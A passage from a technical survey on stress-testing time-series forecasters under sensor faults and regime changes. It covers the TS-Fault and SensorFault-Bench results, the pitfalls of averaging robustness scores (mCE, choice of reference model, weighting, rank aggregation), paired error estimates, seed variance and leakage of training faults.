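Adding missing data to a regime change can raise or lower a model's error. Suppose a gap hides everything after the switch in the earlier example, and the cleaning code fills it with the last old reading, 50. The forecaster that follows recent readings then predicts 50 instead of 70. Its error falls from 361 to 1 if the old regime returns, but rises from 1 to 441 if the new one lasts. Because TS-Fault keeps the target fixed, missing data could make a model look better by hiding the misleading readings.

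Other tests suggest that the gaps cause only a small part of the damage. *t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecasting model of the same name, compares three pretrained models on 12 tasks with gaps alone. Deleting half of the input in blocks multiplied their error by 1.11 to 1.28, and deleting three quarters multiplied it by 1.22 to 1.42. Deleting scattered single readings did slightly more harm than deleting blocks, apparently because these models process readings in groups and scattered gaps damage every group.

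The error measure in the gap-only tests is on the scale of the readings, so a factor of 1.28 corresponds to about 1.6 in squared error. In TS-Fault, the median squared error of the pretrained models rose by factors of roughly 460 to 870. The tests use different models, datasets and gap placement, and the models in the gap-only tests treat missing values as unknown instead of receiving a substitute. These differences seem unlikely to explain such a large disparity. Testing the same models on four versions of each input (clean, gaps only, regime change only, and both) would directly measure the separate and combined effects.

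Zhao and colleagues state four limits of their study. They constructed the faults instead of taking them from incident logs, set their own weights for the placement and difficulty scores, covered no financial, traffic or clinical data, and gave every trained model the same short training. They argue that none of these is likely to change the main pattern. They do not list the fixed target as a limit.

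### The wider case for scenario tests

In October 2026, three of the five TS-Fault researchers argued for such tests in general in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*. They want every test case to include the input, the correct answer, and the fault operator with its settings and difficulty. A utility could then learn, for example, that a forecaster fails when demand surges and a fifth of the meters drop out, instead of receiving one average error.

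As in the TS-Fault paper, they argue that independent random noise cannot imitate structured faults, such as one that spreads from sensor to sensor. They also reject the objection that invented faults are less realistic than recorded ones, because they think a scenario is realistic if it has the right structure, whatever its origin. They add that severe failures are so rare that records contain too few for a proper test, and that developers of self-driving cars already rely on constructed scenarios.

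By that standard, what happens after a fault is also part of the structure. The paper's main examples are the 2020 lockdowns and the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand coincided with failing power plants and sensor outages. Demand really did change in both cases, and a forecaster that returned to the old pattern would have been wrong. TS-Fault takes its targets from a normally operating system, although the paper criticises existing benchmarks for doing the same. The paper's formal definition of a test case allows the target to change, so the framework could include a version of the regime test where the change lasts.

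One of the paper's six design principles is that changes in the mechanism and data loss should have separate settings, so that a tester can measure their individual and joint effects. TS-Fault's operator has these settings, but the published experiments do not vary them independently.

Pretrained models may have been trained on the public datasets that benchmarks use. The paper proposes that faults created at test time reduce this problem, because the model cannot have seen the damaged input before. But with a fixed target, the correct answer is still the original series, so a model that had memorised it could reproduce the original continuation despite the damage and appear robust. The pretrained models' very high errors make it unlikely that this happened on a large scale in TS-Fault, but a future model that memorises more could benefit.

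## What goes wrong when scores are averaged across faults?

A fault test of the load forecaster produces dozens of errors, one for each fault condition. Someone choosing between two forecasters usually wants a single number, which averaging the errors provides. Every average gives each fault a weight, and those weights can determine which forecaster scores better.

### Mean corruption error

The best-known average of this kind is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of photographs that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at level $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging over the 15 corruptions:

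$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \text{CE}^f_c.$$

AlexNet therefore scores 100%. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%, and SqueezeNet scored 104.4%. About half of the 4.4 points above 100% come from JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet scored 134%. It scored between 97% and 109% on each of the other 14 corruptions.

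A network that makes few mistakes on clean photographs usually makes fewer on damaged ones too, so a low mCE may reflect ordinary accuracy more than robustness. The relative mCE counts only the increase in error. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, write it with brackets that the original formula lacks:

$$\text{relative mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

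Suppose one corruption raises the reference network's error from 40% to 80% and a newer network's from 20% to 64%. The newer network looks better on corruption error, at 64/80 = 0.8, but worse on relative corruption error, at 44/40 = 1.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mean corruption error (mCE) fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE did not improve.

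The relative version exaggerates small differences between networks when a corruption barely affects the reference. If the reference loses 1 percentage point and the newer network loses 3, the corruption scores 3. If the other 14 corruptions each score 0.8, this one raises the average from 0.8 to 0.95, although a loss of 3 points may be harmless.

Papers also use the name mCE for different formulas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) calculates it as a plain average of error rates, with no reference network, so its values can't be compared with those above.

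### The reference model can decide the winner

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that for this division "any baseline will do". Any baseline does put the corruptions on a common scale, but different baselines can produce different rankings. In this invented example, classifiers A and B face two corruptions:

| | First corruption | Second corruption | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, error | 10% | 40% | 25% |
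| B, error | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| A, divided by a reference with errors of 10% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B, divided by the same reference | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| A, divided by a reference with errors of 40% and 25% | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.925 |
| B, divided by the same reference | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A ranks above B with the first reference and below it with the second, though neither classifier has changed. Dividing by the reference's error gives more weight to corruptions on which the reference has a low error. With the first reference, one percentage point of error on the first corruption counts five times as much as one on the second. A ranks above B whenever the reference's error on the second corruption is more than 1.5 times its error on the first.

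The geometric mean avoids this problem. It multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, which gives 20 for A and 22.4 for B. Dividing the scores by a reference scales both means by the same factor, so A's mean is always 89% of B's. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on measures of computer performance, warns that the choice of baseline can change rankings under arithmetic and harmonic means, and concludes that normalising is unnecessary at best. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use the geometric mean in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, partly because its rankings don't depend on the baseline.

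But using the geometric mean is still a choice about weights. It ranks A above B here, although B makes fewer mistakes on average. It treats cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% as equal to cutting it from 20% to 10%, even though the first cut prevents twice as many mistakes. That suits someone who cares about proportional improvements, but not someone who cares about the total number of mistakes.

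Shchur and colleagues also limit each error to between 0.01 and 100 times the baseline's, so that extreme values don't dominate the average. The ranking is guaranteed not to depend on the choice of baseline only when errors stay within those limits, and errors in a fault test can easily fall outside them. In TS-Fault, the LSTM's average error under faults was less than 1% of the seasonal naive forecaster's on five of the six datasets.

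The reference matters more when the faults affect it more unevenly. Windmann and colleagues calculated mCE for SensorFault-Bench with the seasonal naive forecaster as the reference, and the seven models ranked in almost the same order as under a plain average of their errors. The reference's error varied little from fault to fault, so the faults kept nearly equal weights.

In TS-Fault, the Naive model has an error of about 1.2 under observation-level faults and roughly 258 under mechanism-level faults. If Naive were the reference, a unit of error under observation-level faults would count about 200 times as much as one under mechanism-level faults. By a rough calculation from the published averages, N-BEATS would score 0.27 and the LSTM 0.30, which is almost a tie, although the mean error of N-BEATS under faults is 28 times higher than the LSTM's.

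### Two forecasters and three faults

Removing the reference does not settle which average to use. Here are two invented load forecasters, with their mean squared errors under three faults:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 8 | 14 |
| Missing data | 12 | 21 |
| Perturbation | 12 | 21 |
| Drift | 36 | 21 |
| Mean fault-time error | 20 | 21 |
| Worst fault-time error | 36 | 21 |
| Mean degradation ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 |

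Forecaster A has the lower mean error, while forecaster B has the lower worst error and the lower mean degradation ratio. All three summaries are correct, so the table alone cannot show which one the utility should buy.

The mean error would settle it if the three faults were equally common in service. Suppose instead that drift makes up a share $d$ of faulted cases and the other two faults split the rest equally. The expected errors are then

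$$\text{A: } 12(1-d) + 36d = 12 + 24d, \qquad \text{B: } 21,$$

so B wins once $d$ exceeds 37.5%. Equal weights put $d$ at 33.3%, just below that point. The plain mean therefore favours A only because it assumes that drift causes no more than a third of the trouble.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world. Their mean corruption error (mCE) instead gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, and they don't show that the 15 are equally common. Laugros and colleagues found that overlap between corruptions also makes the effective weights uneven. Windmann and colleagues have no estimate of how often each of their eight faults occurs, and they acknowledge that a mean over the faults would therefore assume equal weights.

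The number of test cases can also change the weights without anyone choosing them. If the tester has 100 cases each for missing data and perturbation but 200 for drift, and averages all 400, A's error is 24 and B wins. Averaging within each fault first gives A an error of 20, and A wins. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on comparing optimisation software, averages over repeated runs, then over problems, then over groups of problems. It says that other weightings may suit other purposes, and that researchers must state theirs before interpreting any ranking.

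The comparison so far covers only faulted cases, but most forecasts may have clean inputs. If faults affect a share $q$ of all forecasts and every fault is drift, the average error is $8 + 28q$ for A and $14 + 7q$ for B. B has the lower average error only if $q$ is above about 29%. A utility whose meters drift less often should choose A if it cares only about average error.

### Three rankings from TS-Fault

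Zhao and colleagues' TS-Fault results show how much the summary can matter with real models. Their mean error gives the four fault modes equal weight, but for most models two modes contribute nearly all of the error. For the Naive model, the regime change and the cascade account for more than 99% of the total, so its error under the other two modes could double and the mean would hardly change.

Zhao and colleagues rank robustness by the median percentage increase in error because, they argue, a few extreme configurations dominate the mean. However, 884 of the 2,500 results (35%) showed at least a tenfold increase.

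The median also summarizes these results poorly, because half of each model's configurations have nearly harmless observation-level faults and half have far more damaging mechanism-level ones. It falls near the gap between the two groups, so it depends mainly on the worst results under observation-level faults and the best results under mechanism-level faults, and doesn't show typical performance under either.

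This produces some odd rankings. The Naive model ranks fourth for robustness and N-BEATS seventh, even though their mean errors under faults are 129.5 and 21.6. N-BEATS had the smaller median increase in error under both kinds of mechanism-level fault. Naive did better under the time-warped shock, where its median increase was 0%, against 6% for N-BEATS. TCN ranks first even though its error rose at least tenfold in 17 configurations and its average degradation ratio is 7.9. The LSTM ranks second with a ratio of 1.07.

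The table compares the published ranking with two others calculated from the same results. Rank 1 is the most robust of the 21 models.

| Model | Median percentage increase | Mean degradation ratio | Mean fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Naive | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| N-BEATS | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Moirai | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| DLinear | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| iTransformer | 21 | 17 | 11 |
| Rank correlation with clean error, all 21 models | −0.54 | −0.48 | 0.05 |

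The last row affects one of the study's main conclusions. Zhao and colleagues report that models with lower clean error tend to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.54. This pattern holds for both measures that divide by clean error, because they penalise accurate models for having a small denominator. With the mean error under faults, the correlation is about zero. Zhao and colleagues say that their ranking and one based on mean error both support the conclusion that clean accuracy does not predict robustness. That is true, but the stronger claim that accurate models are less robust depends on measuring robustness relative to clean error.

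Missing results can also distort an average. Zhao and colleagues did not run ARIMA on the electricity-load dataset because fitting it to 321 channels was impractical. ARIMA's published mean error under faults, 121.7, therefore covers five datasets, while the other models' means cover six. ETS, another classical model, appears worse with a mean of 126.7, but on the five datasets that both models completed, its mean is 118.4, which is better than ARIMA's.

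### Mean and worst case in SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues checked directly whether their choice of summary changed the outcome. The table gives the best of the seven models on each dataset under four summaries:

| Dataset | Worst degradation ratio | Mean degradation ratio | Mean fault-time error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | TSMixer | TSMixer | GRU | GRU |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | GRU | GRU | GRU | GRU |
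| ETTh1 | GRU | GRU | DLinear | DLinear |
| Traffic | DLinear | GRU | PatchTST | PatchTST |

Replacing the worst ratio with the mean ratio changes which model ranks first only on Traffic, while replacing the mean ratio with the mean error changes it on three datasets. In this benchmark, the choice between relative and absolute error matters more than the choice between averaging across faults and using the worst one.

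An average can hide a fault that removes the top model's lead. On the Traffic dataset, PatchTST has the lowest mean error (0.587, against 0.639 for ModernTCN) and the best mCE. But its worst degradation ratio, 1.676, is the second highest, and under its worst fault its error is higher than ModernTCN's.

The choice of summary score also affects how remedies are judged. On ETTh1, adding RevIN lowered the mean error under faults by 0.026 and improved mCE more than any of the other six methods. It also raised the worst degradation ratio by 0.124, the largest increase among the seven. Both results follow from a fall of 0.045 in clean error. The forecasts improved overall, but faults increased error more in proportion to the lower clean error.

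Dividing a model's fault-time error by a fixed reference can reveal deterioration that is hidden when dividing by the model's own clean error. Suppose a retrained forecaster's clean error rises from 2 to 4 and its fault-time error from 4 to 8. Its degradation ratio is still 2, but any score that divides its fault-time error by a fixed reference doubles. However, the reference can also change which fault looks worst. Windmann and colleagues found that mCE-style scores and degradation ratios gave the same worst fault in only a minority of cases.

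### An average that rewards refusal

Changing the weights does not help if some of the component scores measure the wrong thing. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested large AI models on multiple-choice medical questions with images. They converted each of five tests into a robustness score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no sign of fragility, and took the plain average. These are the scores for two of the models, calculated from the published accuracies:

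| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the images from two sets of questions | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Remove the images from 175 questions that need them | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Reorder the answers, without images | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Replace the wrong answers | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Swap the image for one that fits a different answer | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o is less accurate than GPT-5 but looks much more robust, because the score counts only the drop in accuracy. With images, GPT-4o answered 66.9% of the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly, compared with 80.9% for GPT-5. In the image-swap test, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, but it was still higher than GPT-4o's, which rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

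GPT-4o scored perfectly on the second test because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. Gu and colleagues reasonably suggest that refusing may be the right response. But the first test penalises a model for losing accuracy when the images disappear, so a model that correctly depends on the images would lose points there for behaviour that the second test rewards.

Part of the fourth test's score is odd in a similar way. It treats higher accuracy as a sign of fragility when irrelevant options replace the wrong answers and the image remains. But anyone who understood the question would also do better, because irrelevant options are easier to rule out.

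The first test would need more than 76% of the total weight to put GPT-5 ahead if the other four tests shared the rest equally. The formulas are a bigger problem than the weights, because a model that refused every question would lose no accuracy on any test and would have a perfect average of 1. Gu and colleagues publish accuracy next to each component, which makes such a result easy to spot. They also advise against averaging over tasks that measure different things.

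### Worst cases, medians and quantiles

Comparing models by their worst error doesn't require an estimate of how often each fault occurs, but the result depends on how severe the tester made each fault. In the example with three faults, B wins because A's error reaches 36 under drift. If the tester had used drift at 40% of that intensity, and the extra error is proportional to intensity, A's error under drift would be 19.2. B's worst error would still be 21, from missing data or perturbation, so A would win. The maximum intensity chosen for each fault therefore acts as a hidden weight. The worst error is most informative when those maximums come from the system's own records.

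"Worst" also has several meanings. Windmann and colleagues average each fault's scores over its intensities and then take the worst fault, which can still hide an abrupt failure within the range of intensities. Zhao and colleagues define a worst case over every setting of a fault, but their main tables contain averages. A utility might care about a third meaning, the worst single forecast.

A median ignores how bad the worse half of the results is. A's median fault-time error is 12, whether its error under drift is 36 or 3,600. Higher quantiles, such as the 90th percentile, which only one result in ten exceeds, reflect more of the large errors. But if 8 of 100 fault conditions involve drift and those are the worst 8, the 90th percentile does not reflect how severe they are, though it would if there were 12. Quantiles therefore depend on the mix of conditions just as means do, and work best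 when that mix resembles real service.

### Weighting by frequency and cost

A weighted loss comes closest to what the utility wants to know. If condition $c$ is present in a share $p_c$ of forecasts and causes an average loss $L_c$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_c p_c L_c,$$

where the clean condition is one of the terms. The weakness is that someone has to supply $p_c$ and $L_c$. Suppose the utility's log has 40 incidents of similar length, and 16 of them, or 40%, were drift. That is above the 37.5% threshold and favours B. But with only 40 incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%, so the log doesn't settle the choice.

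The losses matter as much as the fault frequencies. Squared error may be a poor measure of what a bad forecast costs. If A's errors under drift force emergency power purchases that raise its loss from 36 to 60, B has the lower average loss once drift accounts for more than about 19% of faulted cases.

Even the best estimate of expected loss may not be enough when a rare failure is unacceptable. In that case, the utility can first reject any forecaster that exceeds a fixed limit under a plausible fault, then compare the rest by expected loss.

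### Combining ranks

A tester can rank the models under each fault and combine the ranks, to avoid mixing errors of very different sizes. If one model's error doubles, the result then stays the same unless another model overtakes it. Shchur and colleagues use a version called the win rate, which is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. They note that the win rate ignores how much better one model is than another, and that it changes when new models join the comparison.

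The second disadvantage can reverse a result. Forecaster A beats B under two of the three faults, so its average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak forecasters, C and D:

| | Missing data | Perturbation | Drift | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (1st) | 12 (1st) | 36 (4th) | 2.00 |
| B | 21 (2nd) | 21 (2nd) | 21 (1st) | 1.67 |
| C | 30 (3rd) | 30 (3rd) | 30 (2nd) | 2.67 |
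| D | 33 (4th) | 33 (4th) | 33 (3rd) | 3.67 |

Adding C and D moves B ahead of A into first place, even though C and D are worse than B under every fault and nobody would choose them.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares benchmarks with elections, where the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. It applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is roughly that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and keep the order of two candidates independent of a third. Better ranking formulas therefore cannot remove the problem entirely.

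Comparing models two at a time doesn't always produce an overall winner. With three faults, model X can beat Y under two of them, Y can beat Z under two, and Z can beat X under two.

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, and found that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks were, the more its ranking changed after trivial alterations. These alterations include adding weak models or changing the metric in ways that shouldn't matter, according to the accompanying software, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024). This is a problem for fault tests, because a good fault list is deliberately diverse. If every fault ranked the models in the same order, the average would be stable, but most of the faults would be redundant.

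### Checking an average before using it

A tester who does report an average can check how easily the top-ranked model changes by recalculating the ranking with different weights. *BenchScope* (2026) did this for the overall ranking across six language-model benchmarks, using 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models reached first place. With weights closer to equal, the top model still changed in 19% of the trials.

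Comparing forecasters A and B across all weightings doesn't require simulation. If every division of the weight among the three faults is equally likely, the chance that drift receives more than a share $d$ is $(1-d)^2$. B wins when drift's share exceeds 0.375, which happens in $(1 - 0.375)^2$, or 39%, of weightings. A's lead in the mean depends too much on the choice of weights to justify a purchase by itself.

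An even simpler check is to leave out one fault at a time. Without drift, A's mean error is 12 and A wins easily. If either missing data or perturbation is left out instead, A's mean error is 24 and B wins. *BenchScope* found that the choice of benchmarks affected its rankings more than the choice of weights. When it dropped the most redundant of its six benchmarks, the leading model fell to fourth place.

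Random weighting counts implausible mixtures as much as plausible ones, so a tester who knows something about the system should narrow the range. If the utility is confident that drift causes 10% to 25% of its faulted cases, it can ignore the 39%, because A has the lower expected error throughout that range.

### What to report

A report should give the separate results, because readers need them to apply their own weights. The example entries below use forecasters A and B, with invented figures for details not in the earlier table.

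| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | The error measure and number of test cases, with the error of a simple fallback | A 8, B 14, fallback 30; 500 cases |
| Error for each fault and intensity | Physical units, with a separate result for every level | 48-hour gap: A 12, B 21 |
| Combined conditions | The observed error and the error predicted from the separate effects, with the scale | Gap and drift: A 52 (40 by adding), B 29 (28 by adding) |
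| Worst case | The condition, its intensity and any averaging done first | Gap and drift at the levels above: A 52, B 29 |
| Missing results | Every crash, refusal or skipped run, and how the average treats it | None |
| Any average | The formula, the weights, their source and the order of averaging | Mean of three single faults, equal weights assumed: A 20, B 21 |
| Sensitivity check | The weights at which the winner changes, and the result without each fault | B wins if drift exceeds 37.5% of faulted cases, or if the test omits either of the other faults |

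## How far can the results be trusted?

In a fault test, one forecaster may wrongly appear more robust than another because of luck, uneven tuning or training data that contained the faults used in the test. Careful procedure and basic statistics prevent most such mistakes. It is harder to know whether a real difference in the test will also appear when actual sensors fail, because few researchers have checked.

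### A run procedure

Most of these steps come from the protocol that Windmann and colleagues use in SensorFault-Bench.

1. Split the data by time. SensorFault-Bench uses the oldest 60% for training, the next 20% for validation and the newest 20% for testing.
2. Train every candidate with the same tuning budget (up to 40 settings each in SensorFault-Bench). Add simple baselines, such as repeating the last reading or yesterday's load.
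3. Choose each candidate's settings by its error on clean validation data. Then freeze the whole predictor, including the code that cleans, fills and scales the readings.
4. Draw the test cases. For each case and fault condition, draw the start time, the affected channels and any random numbers, and save them all.
5. Run every predictor on the clean readings and on the same faulted copies, starting from the raw data.
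6. Save the error for every predictor, case, condition and draw, because averages alone do not allow a paired comparison.
7. Repeat from step 4 with new fault draws, and from step 2 with new training seeds.

SensorFault-Bench injects its faults after scaling and fills every gap with the last reading. This procedure treats all models alike, but a utility that copied it would not test its own cleaning code. The filling and scaling steps should also be fitted only on data from the training period, because otherwise information about the test period leaks into the predictor.

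The baselines help to catch models that have a low degradation ratio but a high error. On the turbine data, Chronos-2's worst ratio was 1.160, the second lowest of the seven models, but its error on clean data was 0.401, higher than the naive forecaster's 0.389. Under faults, Chronos-2 had the lower error, 0.466 compared with 0.514.

The tester should also record the exact version of every tool and library, because a later rerun may be impossible without that record. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of open-source robustness tools go 180 days without new code within about 3.4 years of their start.

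### The uncertainty in a difference

Suppose forecasters A and B face the same 48-hour gap in five test weeks, with these invented errors:

| Test week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 4 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| Error of B | 6 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 36 | 19 |
| B minus A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Some weeks are much harder than others, but they are hard for both forecasters, and A wins every time. A paired comparison uses this by working with the differences $d_i$. With $n$ cases and a mean difference $\bar{d}$, the standard error is

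$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}.$$

Here it is 0.71. Treating the two rows as separate samples would give 7.2, and A's lead of 3 would look like noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on comparing language models, calls the improvement "free" and recommends the paired version wherever it is feasible.

The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, here 4.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes 1.96 as the conventional threshold, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. That threshold assumes a large sample. With five cases the right multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval for B's extra error runs from about 1 to 5.

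### More draws or more cases?

It is tempting to take a few test weeks and damage each one in hundreds of random ways. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a way of splitting scores that shows why this has limited value. Each score has a part that belongs to the test case and a part that is random noise. In a fault test, much of the noise comes from where the fault happens to fall. If the differences between two forecasters vary by $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ from case to case and by $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ from draw to draw, then $n$ cases with $m$ draws each give

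$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{case}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{m}\right).$$

Extra draws shrink only the second term. With $\sigma_{\text{case}} = 6$ and $\sigma_{\text{draw}} = 8$:

| Test cases | Draws per case | Runs per forecaster | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.35 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.71 |

The last design has a tenth as many runs as the one above it but about half the standard error. A tester who treated the 2,000 runs as independent would report a standard error of 0.22, about a sixth of the correct value.

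Overlapping windows cause the same problem, but it is harder to see. SensorFault-Bench draws 10,000 test windows per dataset. On ETTh1, the test period lasts about 145 days and each window spans eight, so only about 18 windows fit without overlapping. The published 95% interval for DLinear's fault-time error, 0.542 to 0.553, comes from resampling those 10,000 windows. It shows how precisely the benchmark measured the error over those five months, but the error in a different five months could easily fall outside it.

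*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error for test cases that come in related groups. For paired differences, it adds the products of deviations within each group $c$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(d_{i,c}-\bar{d})(d_{j,c}-\bar{d}).$$

A simpler method is to cut the test period into blocks longer than one window, average the differences within each block, and treat each block as one case. For a degradation ratio, the tester can resample whole blocks and recompute the ratio each time.

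A worst-fault score tends to be too high, especially with small samples, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. Using half of the blocks to find the worst fault and the other half to measure it removes this bias.

### Training the same model again

When Windmann and colleagues redrew the test windows and faults four times, no model's worst degradation ratio changed by more than 0.106. Across three training seeds, the ratio varied by at most 0.118 for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For the other two, it varied by 0.342 (TSMixer on the turbine data) and 2.113 (PatchTST on the Beijing data).

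To investigate the PatchTST result, they examined 14 versions from the same search whose clean validation losses were within 3% of the best. Four of these combined a wide network with a high learning rate. Spike was the worst fault for all four, and their degradation ratios averaged 2.388. Noise was the worst fault for the other ten, and their ratios averaged 1.332. The two groups had almost the same clean error, so choosing a version on clean data could select either kind.

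A utility that buys a single trained forecasting model needs the test result for that exact model. If it retrains the model every month, it also needs to know how much the results vary between training runs, and it should repeat the fault test before putting each new version into service.

### Training on the test's own faults

A forecasting model can learn patterns specific to the way faults are simulated in training. If every simulated gap lasts six hours and repeats the last reading, the model may learn to ignore runs of exactly six equal values. It will then do very well on a test with the same gaps, but that result may not hold for a real outage, which may last seven hours or leave zeros. For this reason, the definition of corruption robustness in Wang and colleagues' survey requires training data without any of the test corruptions.

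Including even a small amount of a test corruption in the training data can lower the error on that corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture decreased, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

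Leaving the exact test corruption out of training may not be enough either. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of images, without any motion blur. These classifiers still did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

They then checked whether published training methods had improved robustness in general or only on ImageNet-C. They built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, as measured by a neural network's internal features. They set the intensities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set (57.7%) as on the old one (58.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the ordinary network's error, calculated from the published figures.

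| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all of it. Several methods still helped, so the progress on ImageNet-C was partly general. (ANT and the two DeepAugment rows use networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their gains are less comparable.)

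The new set is not definitive, because any short list of held-out faults can make a method look better or worse than it is. Without two of the set's ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network.

### Separate training faults in SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench reserves seven faults for training and scores models on the eight described earlier. The last column below is a judgement based on the published definitions.

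| Training faults | Effect at full strength | Most similar scored fault |
|---|---|---|
| LinearDrift, NonlinearDrift | An offset grows to one standard deviation during the input | Drift |
| Scaling, TimeVaryingScaling | Standardised readings double, at once or gradually | Attenuation, in the opposite direction |
| TrimmingConstant, TrimmingVarying | Readings more than one standard deviation from the mean are cut off or shrunk | Attenuation |
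| PacketLoss | Short bursts repeat the last reading | StuckSensor and MissingData |

Fault augmentation, which trains models on these seven faults, gave unstable results. The table shows the average change in the worst degradation ratio across five models, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Dataset | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | −0.039 | −0.218 | +0.009 |
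| Penmanshiel WT08 | −0.019 | +0.043 | −0.052 |
| ETTh1 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Traffic | −0.025 | −0.009 | −0.043 |

On the Beijing data, the method would have looked excellent if it had been run only with the second seed. Most of the improvement with that seed came from PatchTST, whose very high ratio fell from 3.460 to 2.445. With the third seed, the method made PatchTST worse by 0.161. Without PatchTST, the average changes for the three seeds are −0.033, −0.018 and −0.029, a small but consistent improvement.

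Traffic is the only dataset where the method helped by more than a few thousandths with every seed. The worst fault for most models there was MissingData, which repeats old readings, as does PacketLoss, one of the training faults. The gain may therefore come partly from the similarity between the two faults, much as shifted images helped with motion blur. Nobody has tested this, but retraining without PacketLoss would be an easy check.

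Faults can also leak through the choice of settings. In a side experiment, Windmann and colleagues chose among trained versions by their error on validation data with the eight scored faults. This changed which version was chosen in 18 of 28 searches. With the first training seed, the improvement from fault augmentation grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on Traffic, although no model had trained on a scored fault. A utility that knows which faults to expect may reasonably choose its forecaster this way, but it then needs other faults to test how the chosen model handles unexpected ones.

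### Holding out combinations

Testers who reserve some combinations of faults for testing, as recommended earlier, can still train the model on every known single fault. For example, they might train the forecaster on missing data, perturbation and drift separately, and on missing data with perturbation. They would keep missing data with drift, perturbation with drift, and all three together for the final test.

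Different kinds of held-out faults answer different questions:

| Held out of training | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New random draws of a familiar fault | The model memorised particular gaps or spikes |
| Higher intensities | The model fails beyond the range it trained on |
| Combinations of familiar faults | The model handles the faults separately but not together |
| Whole types of fault | The model learned to handle only the types it trained on |

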